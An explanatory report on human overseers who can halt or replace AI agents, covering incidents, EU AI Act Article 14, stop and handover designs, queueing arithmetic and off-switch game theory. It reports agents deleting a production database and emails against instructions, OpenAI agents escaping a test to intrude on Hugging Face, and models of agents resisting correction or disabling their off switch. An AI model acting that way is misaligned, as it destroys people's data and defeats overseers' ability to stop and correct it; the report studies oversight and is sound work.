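# Human Overseers Who Can Stop or Replace an AI Agent, and What They Do to Its Performance

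## What does it mean to give a human the power to remove an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions to reach a goal, using software tools or acting in the physical world. Companies use agents to write and deploy software, conduct business and handle chores such as email. Some of the mistakes agents make do lasting damage, so many people who deploy them keep a human overseer, who watches the agent and has authority to intervene. The strongest form of that authority is removal power, which is both the authority and the practical ability to stop the agent in the middle of a task or replace it with someone or something else. The effect of this power on results is disputed. An overseer may catch an error that would have ruined the job, but may also slow the job down or stop a run that was going well.

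An incident on 26 February 2026 had most of the elements of the power to remove an AI agent. Alexey Grigorev, who runs free online courses in data engineering, was moving a website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. He was at the screen and could read the agent's commands and interrupt it. He described the evening in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in his newsletter under the name alexeyondata, and in *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Rootly, which makes incident-management software.

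The agent worked through Terraform, a program that builds and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it has built in a state file. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated his live systems as non-existent and planned about a hundred new resources where he expected five or six. He had switched off the agent's permission prompts, so it was already creating the resources while he was still taking in the number. He stopped it, but some duplicates already existed, so he told the agent to find and delete those and leave the live systems alone.

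Meanwhile, Grigorev fetched the state file from the old computer. The agent unpacked it into the working folder, replacing the new state file, and he did not notice. The agent then proposed running a single destroy command, which deletes everything listed in the state file, instead of deleting items one by one. Terraform had made the duplicates, so this seemed sensible to him and he let it run. The command deleted the database with two and a half years of students' coursework, the network and servers around it, and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he could not see from his account and restored it about 24 hours later, with 1,943,200 rows in one table alone. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* gives the same date and losses, but it draws on Grigorev's post and one press report, so the details come largely from him.

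Grigorev was a co-located overseer, meaning he sat in the same session as the agent and saw what it did as it did it. Such an overseer can override the agent by changing or refusing one action while the agent keeps the task. Grigorev would have overridden the agent if he had refused the destroy command and told it to go on deleting duplicates one at a time. A halt stops the agent from taking any further action on the task. Grigorev briefly halted the agent when he interrupted the first command, but he soon gave it the clean-up to do. Replacement hands the unfinished task to a person, another model or an earlier version of the same model. Grigorev replaced the agent during the repair, when he withdrew its permission to run commands or write files, and from then on he reviewed every plan and ran every command himself. Removal power covers halts and replacements but not overrides, because an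 overridden agent keeps the task. Products differ a good deal in their mechanisms for stopping an agent and handing over its work.

### Formal and effective authority

Grigorev owned the system, so he clearly had the right to stop the destroy command, and he had shown earlier that evening that his stop control worked. Yet he told Rootly, "I saw it and didn't stop it". He had formal authority, meaning that the rules permitted him to act, but he lacked effective authority, which requires an overseer to know enough, in time, to act well.

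The law deals mostly with the formal kind of power. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build them so that a person can halt them in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties will not apply before December 2027, and many agents may fall outside the high-risk class. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, object that Article 14 assumes a person can follow the agent's behaviour in real time and that someone can still reverse its actions. They add that the Act obliges providers to specify oversight measures but hardly obliges users to put them into practice.

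*The Law of Stop* (2026) raises a different objection, that the Act does not specify who may order a halt, on what evidence and with what expertise, or what follows when a stop fails, comes too late or turns out to be wrong. The person responsible for stopping the agent may then be blamed for something they never controlled. Grigorev called the incident his own fault, which is easy to accept because he chose the settings himself, but it would be much harder to blame an employee who had inherited them.

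*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats authority, defined as access and permissions, as one of several things an overseer needs. The overseer also needs the skill to intervene, the willingness to do it, a correct understanding of the situation and, where several people share the job, coordination with the others.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), a group from computer science, philosophy, psychology and law, describe the gap between the two kinds of authority more exactly. They start from the premise that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

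Causal power is the ability to make a sufficient difference to the relevant part of the world. Someone who can only observe lacks it, and so does someone whose stop button does not work, which Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, instructed her agent, built on the OpenClaw software, to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her emails anyway. She had the right to stop it, but according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, which reproduces her posts, she could not do so from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it and kill the processes there. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in its register of AI incidents, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

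Epistemic access means knowing enough about the decision at hand: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. The knowledge need not be perfect. Grigorev did not meet this condition, because he did not know that the state file had changed. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on how agents behave under reduced supervision, lists an independent basis for judgement among the requirements for oversight during a run. The lack of one explains much of what went wrong that evening. Grigorev believed that the agent was deleting duplicates because the agent's own output reported it, and the agent also gave him a plausible reason to use the destroy command. He could have learned more from the state file itself.

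An overseer who has too little time can lack both knowledge and causal power. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single call to its cloud provider. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives this account in Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*. The deletion took nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a summary labelled as AI-generated, adds that the outage lasted 30 hours. A person watching could not realistically have read the command, understood it and intervened in nine seconds. Either an overseer has to act before such an action starts, or something other than a person has to act. *The Law of Stop* likewise concludes that the safest design is sometimes one in which the machine stops itself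 and only then summons a human.

Self-control means that the overseer can choose any option open to her and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues count even a reflex, such as slamming the stop button milliseconds before a factory robot injures a worker. Severe lack of sleep can remove self-control, and so can a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. A long run of good results has a similar effect, because people begin to rely on the system's output instead of checking for themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. It is hard to judge whether Grigorev's self-control failed in this sense. It was about eleven at night and he was busy with a second computer while the agent worked, but he saw the command and made a decision about it.

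The remaining condition is fitting intentions, which means the overseer has to want to reduce the risk while giving due weight to the interests of users and others. A malicious overseer clearly fails this condition, but conflicting roles are a more common problem. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must correct an unfair screening system and also invite only the best candidates, when the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. An overseer who must justify every override in writing may also let doubtful outputs pass. Grigorev held two roles as well, since he wanted to keep the database safe but also to finish the job cheaply and soon. He had earlier turned down the agent's advice to keep the new site in a separate setup, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

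Each of these conditions can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much of each is enough in a given setting. They note that the first three are the usual conditions for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. This gives the complaint about blame some philosophical support, because on this account a person without causal power or adequate knowledge is not responsible for the outcome, even if the organisation formally assigns them responsibility. Designers have the most influence over the conditions that depend on the system. These correspond roughly to oversight strength, meaning how much an overseer can see, how early, and how far they can act without asking anyone. Self-control and intentions depend more on training, workload and the design of the overseer's job.

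### Four measures of performance

An overseer could meet all four conditions, reduce risk, and still leave the agent less useful than before. Any claim about the effect of oversight therefore needs a wider notion of performance than safety. Four measures cover most of what people care about:

- **Task success:** whether the job reaches the required result, whoever finishes it.
- **Harm avoided:** the damage that an intervention prevented, less any damage it caused.
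- **Time taken:** the time from the start of the task to its end, including every pause in which the agent waits for a person.
- **Human hours spent:** all the time people put into watching, reading, deciding and repairing. An overseer who watches for eight hours and never touches the control has spent eight hours.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, calls for evaluators to assess a related list rather than just check for an approval button: detection, quality of intervention, time, cognitive load and recovery outcome. Detection and quality of intervention help explain the results that the four measures record. Cognitive load is a real omission from the four, and hours are a poor substitute for it because an hour of tense watching tires a person more than an hour of routine.

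Grigorev's first stop did well on some measures and badly on others. It avoided some harm by keeping the agent from building the rest of a hundred unwanted resources. But it left the website's move no further along and created a clean-up that took time and attention, and the disaster happened during that clean-up. The stop was right given what he knew at the time. Whether it led to a better outcome is less clear, because nobody can test what would have happened if the agent had finished building the duplicates and he had sorted them out later.

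If Grigorev had stopped the agent before the destroy command, he would have saved the database and avoided a day's outage, though the clean-up would have been slower. If the state file had not changed, the same stop would have slowed the clean-up just as much and saved nothing. Grigorev did not know about the file, so the two situations looked identical to him. A missed stop is a failure to halt a run that someone should have halted, and a wrongful stop is the halt of a run that would have ended well. An overseer who cannot tell the two situations apart can make fewer missed stops only by making more wrongful ones. Better knowledge would let the overseer avoid this trade-off, but getting it usually takes human hours.

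### Why people expect a trade-off, and why some do not

Armies and firms have long paired decision-makers with a second authority, such as the political commissars who shared command in the Red Army or the boards that can dismiss a chief executive. In both settings people have argued over whether the second authority does more harm than good, and the debate about AI agents is similar.

People buy an agent largely for its ability to work without them. Gardhouse and colleagues note that effective oversight, even where possible, can impose significant costs and undermine that ability. Claude Code has settings that determine when the agent must ask permission, and Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that some programmers let it decide more on its own, in part because this saves time. Grigorev had done so, and even after losing the database he told Rootly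 that he did not want to go back to the old way of working. *Keeping an Eye on AI* counts the effort and delay of intervening and the harm a mistaken intervention can do, as well as the harm of doing nothing.

Critics of oversight, whose case Sterz and colleagues review, also argue that firms often build an AI system because they hope it will decide better than human experts, and then appoint the same experts to catch its errors. If the system does decide better, an overseer who trusts her own judgement will often overrule it when it is right.

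The contrary expectation is that a good overseer improves results, because people and machines make different mistakes and each can catch some of the other's. The evidence in Sterz and colleagues' review is mixed. Operators sometimes catch automated systems' errors, but they also miss errors when they rely too much on the system and overrule accurate outputs when they distrust it. One of the clearer gains comes from a method in which the machine produces a short set of answers that contains the right one with a known probability. A human chooses from the set unless it contains only one answer, in which case that answer is used. On some tasks, joint accuracy was higher when the human could choose only from that set. This lends only limited support to giving humans the power to remove an agent, because the task was classification, which is very different from running an agent, and the improvement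 came from giving the human less room to intervene.

A July 2025 survey of programmers by the cloud company Fastly, cited by Nolan, offers some more direct evidence that skilled overseers help. Senior engineers shipped nearly 2.5 times as much AI-generated code as junior ones, which Nolan attributes to the seniors' skill at catching mistakes before they compound. But nearly 30% of seniors said that fixing AI output took up most of the time they had saved, compared with 17% of juniors. The juniors' figure may be lower only because they notice fewer of the faults.

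The improvement in Anthropic's Project Vend, in which a Claude agent ran an office vending machine, can't be attributed to human oversight, though people could also cite it for the optimistic view. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the first run lost money, partly because the agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Months later, Anthropic repeated the experiment with improved models and better oversight tools, and performance in its own offices improved substantially. But the company changed the models and the oversight at the same time, and one of the new overseers was a second AI agent acting as chief executive. The same system also lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation 5.

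## How can a system let an overseer stop or replace an agent?

Anthropic gave the second run of Project Vend better oversight tools, which could mean anything from a log that someone reads the next morning to a check before every action. Many systems have had no working way to stop them. For *The Law of Stop*, two language models from different laboratories independently coded about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. The paper retained 1,213 of these and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means for one, while cases of informational and economic harm mostly lacked the legal or institutional means. The 80% figure probably overstates the problem, because a run that someone stopped before it did damage would seldom enter a collection of harms.

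### Five designs, from weakest to strongest

Oversight strength has several parts, so any ranking of designs is rough. The order here mainly follows how early the overseer can act.

The weakest design is review after the fact. The overseer sees the finished work, or a log of it, and can reject it, repair it or change the rules for the next run, but can't remove the agent because the task is already over. This design suits programming fairly well because, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes, a coding agent can work in an isolated copy of the software, and reviewers can see exactly which lines it changed and can often revert a bad change. It suits payments and emails badly. Reviewing everything is also hard. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82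 test answers that an AI had graded, which is less than 15 seconds each. Participants often checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. These were small workshops about grading, so they are better evidence of how the job feels than of how many errors people catch.

An overseer with a live display and a stop control can watch each step as the agent takes it and stop the agent if needed. A stopped task stays unfinished unless someone resumes or reassigns it. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, studied 22 agent systems and found that they commonly display plans, reasoning and actions as the agent works. They point out that the displayed reasoning may not match what drives the agent, and that too much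 detail can overwhelm the reader. Some products require supervision only at sensitive moments. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, has a "watch mode" that requires the user's direct supervision on sites such as email and banking, though a user can be present without paying attention.

A stop control must also work from wherever the overseer is. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, reports that users who regained control generally did so from outside the interface, through a second device, an administrator or, in one case, police entering an apartment. Summer Yue did the same when she ran to her computer.

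Takeover also lets the overseer control the browser, the files or some of the steps in the agent's workflow. They then see the working environment directly instead of through the agent's account, which gives them the independent basis for judgement that Grigorev lacked. They may finish the task or hand it back to the agent. Takeover requires more of the overseer than a stop button does, because they have to be able to do the work.

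A system can require approval for selected actions, so that an overseer decides before they take effect. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a procedure in which the system pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. Refusing an action is only an override, but the pause gives the overseer time to stop or replace the agent. An approval requirement would have held the command behind the nine-second deletion at PocketOS until somebody had read it.

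The difficulty is choosing which actions to hold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests five criteria: whether the action is reversible, whether it affects other people or outside systems, how confident the agent is about what the user wants, what the action costs, and whether the agent has done it before in this context. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly accepts a log and a later check for ordinary navigation, but generally calls for a preview or explicit approval for high-impact actions. In Grigorev's case, such rules would have held the destroy command, but he saw that command anyway and let it run. The earlier unpacking of an old state file made the command so destructive, and the rules would probably have let that step through because it was local and seemed harmless. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* makes the general point that a series of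 individually permitted actions can lead to a result nobody would have permitted.

Requiring approval for every action closes that gap in principle, because the overseer sees each action before it happens and the agent can do nothing without consent. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) considers this impossible once agents carry out long and complex chains of actions, and *Agent-Native Applications* warns that reviews get worse when requests are too frequent or rushed. An overseer who sees two hundred commands one at a time may also understand the task less well than someone who watches the whole run. The Singapore document therefore recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. This is sensible only if the agent's record includes the actions that reviewers refused, since its results under close review partly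 reflect the reviewers' work.

### Agents that pause to ask

An agent can trigger the pause itself. In *Agent-Native Applications*, a review can begin at a checkpoint the designers set in advance, or when the agent is uncertain or finds its instructions unclear. The orchestrator, the program that coordinates the work, can also start a review if it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs. The agent sends its requests for review to the orchestrator, which decides whether to involve a person.

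Common technical standards already let an agent pause for input without ending the task or starting again. Agent2Agent, a protocol through which agents exchange work, has an "input-required" state in which a task waits for information and then continues under the same identifiers. The Model Context Protocol, which connects AI applications to tools and data, lets a tool's server send a structured question to the user, who can accept, reject or cancel.

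Self-pausing is easy to add, and it can reveal an ambiguity that an outside observer would miss. But it depends on the agent noticing a doubt, and Grigorev's agent instead gave a plausible reason for the destroy command. An agent may also ignore an instruction to ask, as Yue's did, so a gate in the surrounding software is stronger because it applies whatever the model decides. Progent, a system that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews, checks each tool call against fixed rules. It can narrow an agent's permissions automatically but needs approval to widen them.

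Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent asking for approval will subtly nudge the user towards giving it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) criticizes designers for building agents that present their processing on their own terms, when the display should serve the needs of the person overseeing them. A request for approval should at least include evidence that the overseer can check without relying on the agent's explanation.

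### Halting an agent

Suppose an agent is paying 200 supplier invoices, and the overseer presses stop after noticing a wrong account number. The system must first block new actions by refusing further payment commands, cancelling any that are waiting, and halting any other agents that this one has given work to. It should also withdraw the agent's access to the bank account, because permissions can outlast the session in which someone granted them.

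Stopping an agent is harder when nobody controls every part of its activity. *The Law of Stop* compares an escalator, which anyone can stop with one button, with AI agents, where a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, but it could hardly halt the agents themselves because it didn't know who operated them. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

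The system must next deal with actions in progress. One payment may have reached the bank but not yet appear in the company's accounts. The system could abort at once, which might leave a paid invoice marked as unpaid, or finish the current step, which might send money to the wrong account. Feng and colleagues list both options without recommending either, and no single rule could suit every action. Developers therefore have to choose beforehand for each kind of action, just as engineers plan the order in which operators must shut down a chemical plant.

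The halt should leave the system in a safe state, where it can remain without causing further harm. For the invoices, the bank's records and the company's accounts would agree and nothing would be waiting to go out. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that such a state always exists for agents that take irreversible actions. They also argue that emergency kill switches require someone to specify the triggering events in advance, which is often impossible in new situations. That objection applies mainly to automatic switches, because a person can press stop for a reason that nobody foresaw.

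The last step is to undo what can be undone. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, distinguishes between rolling back the agent's internal state, a partly completed workflow, and effects on the outside world such as payments and deletions. It finds that rollback of outside effects is the rarest, although it matters most. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* explains that an interface can't simply add undo later, because an operation can be reversed only if it preserved what the reversal needs. Grigorev recovered his database because Amazon still had a copy.

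If a system can't restore the old state directly, it may be able to run a compensating action, such as requesting a refund. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, describes two systems that do this. SagaLLM prepares compensating actions when it plans the workflow and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions, and a separate undo agent works backwards through it. Both systems depend on the cooperation of outside parties, such as a supplier who may refuse to return the money.

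Undoing can also cause new errors. If the system restores the agent's memory to a point before a payment but the payment itself is not reversed, the agent may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reviews a security study that demonstrated five types of failure, including these double payments, across five software frameworks. A proposed remedy, ACRFence, logs irreversible effects so that a restored run takes them into account.

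After an agent is stopped, someone must decide whether and when it may resume. *The Law of Stop* describes how the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. After training a filter against the method of bypassing safeguards that had prompted the order, it restored access in stages, ending on 1 July. The condition for resuming was fairly clear, but the halt was far broader than the order required. Coarse controls like this are common. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* found that limiting controls, where they existed at all, usually covered a whole capability, as when the design company Figma disabled its Make Design feature. An overseer with only a coarse control has to stop good runs along with bad ones.

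### Replacing an agent

To replace an agent, an overseer must stop it and choose a successor. A person can bring independent knowledge and take responsibility for the result, but needs time to understand the unfinished work. Another model can start sooner. In Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, filters sent individual requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. This happened automatically, without an overseer, and gave up some capability for safety. An earlier version of the same agent is a reasonable choice when an update has caused the fault, because its operators already know how it behaves.

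None of these successors helps much if the fault lies outside the agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* treats an agent as a model together with the software around it, the environment and the person or institution that delegates the task, so changing only the model leaves the rest in place. A second model that read Grigorev's old state file might well have proposed the same command, particularly as models can share training data and make similar mistakes. The software may also suit the original model better than its successor, since the design of an agent's commands and feedback affects its results even when the model stays the same.

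The successor then needs the task's state. For the invoices, that includes the instructions, the list of payments made, the payment that was in progress, the reason for the halt and permission to use the bank account. Neither a conversation history nor a copy of the files contains all of this. *AgentRewind* (2026) notes that ordinary checkpointing tools restore files and running programs but don't give an agent a way to recover a long task. Its system restores the agent's context and environment together, and keeps a memory of earlier attempts so the agent can use what it learned. The system returns the same agent to an earlier point instead of bringing in a new one, but a successor would need much the same information.

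Some of what the first agent learned is easily lost. For example, it may have found that one supplier's invoices have misleading dates but not recorded this anywhere its successor will look. A human successor may get a complete transcript but not have time to read it. Transferring everything is also risky, because the successor may inherit the false belief that led to the halt. It is safer to pass on the first agent's notes as claims to check, and to get the list of completed payments from the bank.

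When an overseer replaces an agent, the system should cancel the old agent's access and give the successor only the access it needs for the remaining work. Restoring a checkpoint should not revive an old permission, a problem called "authority resurrection" in ACRFence. If a person takes over for a few steps and then returns the task, the agent needs a record of what the person changed, or it will act on outdated information.

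### One overseer for each agent, or one for several

A co-located overseer knows the task and can respond quickly, but spends a lot of time waiting. A shared overseer wastes less time, but the agents may have to wait in a queue whose size is easy to underestimate.

Suppose each agent raises 6 requests an hour, and a review takes 2 minutes on average. In M/M/1, the simplest model with random arrivals, review times also vary randomly around their average, and one overseer handles the requests in order. If the agents together raise λ requests per hour and the overseer can review μ per hour, here 30, the overseer is busy for a share ρ = λ/μ of the time, and the average wait before a review begins is ρ/(μ − λ) hours. This wait is 0.2/24 of an hour (0.5 minutes) with one agent and 0.8/6 of an hour (8 minutes) with four.

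| Agents per overseer | Share of time the overseer is reviewing | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.5 minutes |
| 2 | 40% | 1.3 minutes |
| 3 | 60% | 3 minutes |
| 4 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 5 | 100% | grows without limit |

Four times as many agents make the wait sixteen times as long, even though the overseer is still free for a fifth of the hour. The wait is also sensitive to review time. If switching between tasks makes each review take 2.5 minutes instead of 2, four agents are enough to make the queue grow without limit.

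The model assumes that agents keep raising requests at the same rate while they wait, so it fits agents that have other work to do. An agent that stops completely at each request can't raise another until it gets an answer. If all four agents stop this way, and each raises 6 requests per hour of actual work, the corresponding model gives an average wait of only about 1.3 minutes. Each agent then works about 75% of the time, compared with 83% if it had its own overseer. Sharing one overseer would reduce each agent's working time by roughly a tenth and free three people for other jobs, which many organisations would accept.

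A delay by the overseer is much more dangerous under live watching than at an approval gate. At a gate, the action waits for review, whereas an agent under live watching keeps acting while its overseer is busy with another. Approval gates are therefore better suited to sharing one overseer among several agents, and the overseer can shorten the queue by taking urgent requests first and reviewing low-risk ones in batches. It is less certain that people can do this well all day. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* discusses Magentic-UI, a research prototype that lets a person manage several tasks and approve actions, and concludes that its tests do not show that supervision with many approvals stays effective over long periods or at high volume.

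Even a dedicated overseer can have divided attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that the overseer is often also the user, as Grigorev was. Giving the two jobs to different people would remove that conflict but require more human hours.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law leaves most of these choices open. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people assigned to oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate", to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to intervene in its operation or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" control. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so a provider could combine several of the five designs.

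The article is stricter about remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the user acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. The article doesn't cover replacement, so it imposes no duty to name a successor, transfer the task's state or set conditions for resuming. Other laws often require less. *The Law of Stop* examines forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and finds binding stopping requirements in only seven. None fully specifies how to coordinate a halt, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

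Article 14 does not apply yet. A 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

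The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites in its recitals the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for amending the AI Act. According to the Parliament's briefing, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026, on quality management. Providers designing a stop control must therefore now decide largely for themselves what counts as a safe state.

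## When is it worth letting a human stop the agent?

An organisation with a working stop control still has to decide which actions should wait for the person who holds it. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on one another, offers a way to weigh the bad actions that waiting prevents against the delay and the good actions stopped by mistake. Most of the models address a slightly different question, whether an agent designed to serve someone has any reason to leave that person's off switch working. The same arithmetic applies, because such an agent should wait exactly when waiting is worth more to that person than not waiting.

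### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the basic model, in which an agent considering one action has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the agent off.

Let U be the action's value to the human, which may be positive or negative. She knows U but can't write down her preferences in full, so the agent has only a set of possible values for U and a probability for each. The agent's only goal is to make her as well off as possible, whereas employees in most economic models also have interests of their own.

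If the human never makes a mistake, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields max(U, 0), the larger of U and zero. Waiting is therefore worth the expected value of max(U, 0), which is its average weighted by probability. Acting is worth the expected value of U, and switching off is worth zero. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or zero, waiting is worth at least as much as either alternative. It is strictly better whenever U might be positive and might be negative, even if the agent is almost sure that the action is good.

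For example, suppose U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because the human stops the bad action and loses nothing. The difference of 6 is the expected loss she prevents.

The result depends on the human choosing according to U, the action's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast her with lightning, which might also switch the agent off but would do so whether or not the action was good. Stopping the agent at random half the time would reduce the value of the example action from 1 to 0.5.

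### Human error and the cost of waiting

Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, and waiting takes time and attention worth c. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e − c = 7 − 13e − c. This beats acting as long as 13e + c is below 6. If the human is wrong 20% of the time, waiting is better when c is below 3.4. If c is zero, the human can be wrong up to 46% of the time.

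That limit is so lenient because the example action is barely worth taking. The next table uses the same gain of 10 and loss of 20, but with a more reliable agent.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a faultless human | Highest error rate at which free waiting still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
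| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

As the agent improves, the human can add less and must be far more accurate to help at all. The human can be less accurate when the possible loss is larger. If the action is good 99% of the time but a bad one loses 500 instead of 20, as deleting a database might, the human can be wrong about 34% of the time before the agent does better acting alone. This supports the common practice of holding irreversible or very harmful actions for approval and letting routine ones through.

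A single error rate is rather crude, since a huge loss is usually easier to recognise than a small one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. She allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how erratic she is. She makes almost no errors when β is near zero, and her choices become close to random when it is very high. If β is 10 in the original example, she wrongly stops 27% of good actions but allows only 12% of bad ones, and waiting for her decision is worth about 4.4 if the delay itself causes no loss.

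They then assume that the agent's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how fast the probability of approval rises as U rises, E[π′(U)] is its average, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human reverses what the agent would otherwise have done. The first term is the value gained because the reversals depend on U, and it grows with the agent's uncertainty. The second is the value that would be lost if the reversals were random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the task is clear and the toddler is a very poor judge of driving.

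Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dispense with both the bell curve and the particular formula for errors. They treat an erring human as a rational player who sometimes pursues the opposite of her real interests. When she has only two choices, any mistake amounts to that. The agent's best option then depends on just five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each of those two cases. (The theorem as printed contains an error in the value of waiting, but the last line of its proof is correct.)

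This general version separates wrongful stops from missed stops. If the human stops a share w of good actions and misses a share m of bad ones, waiting in the original example is worth 7(1 − w) − 6m − c. Someone who approves everything has w = 0 and m = 1, so waiting for her is worth 1 − c, which is the value of acting immediately minus c for the delay.

How much each error matters depends on how reliable the agent is. When the action is good 95% of the time, waiting is worth 9.5(1 − w) − m − c. Wrongly stopping a tenth of good actions lowers that value by 0.95, nearly everything a faultless human could add, while missing a tenth of bad ones lowers it by only 0.1. For a reliable agent doing work of moderate risk, an overseer who stops too readily therefore loses much more value than one who sometimes misses a fault.

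### Agents that are too sure or too unsure

In the off-switch game, the agent decides whether to wait based on its own estimate of U. An agent that is certain of U will wait only for a human it considers faultless, because by its own estimate any other human can only make the result worse. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for several models of imperfect humans, in a version where the agent learns about the human's preferences from a message she sends. The agent needs some uncertainty to leave its switch alone, but uncertainty is not always enough.

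Making an agent less sure of what people want makes it more willing to wait for a human, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated this effect for an agent given a noisy reading of each customer's preferences. The agent produced the most value when it was as uncertain as the reading justified. With more uncertainty than that, it could no longer tell which action to propose, and the loss in value was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

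Overconfidence causes a different problem, because it can make the agent act when it should wait for the human. Suppose the action in the original example is good 70% of the time but the agent's estimate is 99%, and the human errs 10% of the time. By the agent's estimate, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 8.9, so it acts. The true values are 1 for acting and 5.7 for waiting. A gate in the surrounding software that made the agent wait would therefore gain 4.7, but it would lose 0.8 if the agent's estimate were right. The case for enforcing a stop depends on how far people can trust the agent's confidence, as well as on how accurate the human is.

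*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, cites a related result by Carey that an agent built to be uncertain about its goal can still resist correction if it starts with wrong beliefs about the human's rationality or values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another gap in their model, where the human's decision is the only source of information about U. If the agent could learn about U elsewhere, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

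Other researchers look for an approach that doesn't depend on the agent's uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* describes a proposal by Thornley for an agent with incomplete preferences. Such an agent would have no preference between a longer run and a shorter one, so it would have no reason to prevent shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models an agent that can block or cause its own shutdown, and requires it to do neither while still working effectively when nobody stops it.

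### When each side knows something the other does not

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant about the action, but Grigorev did not when he let the destroy command run.

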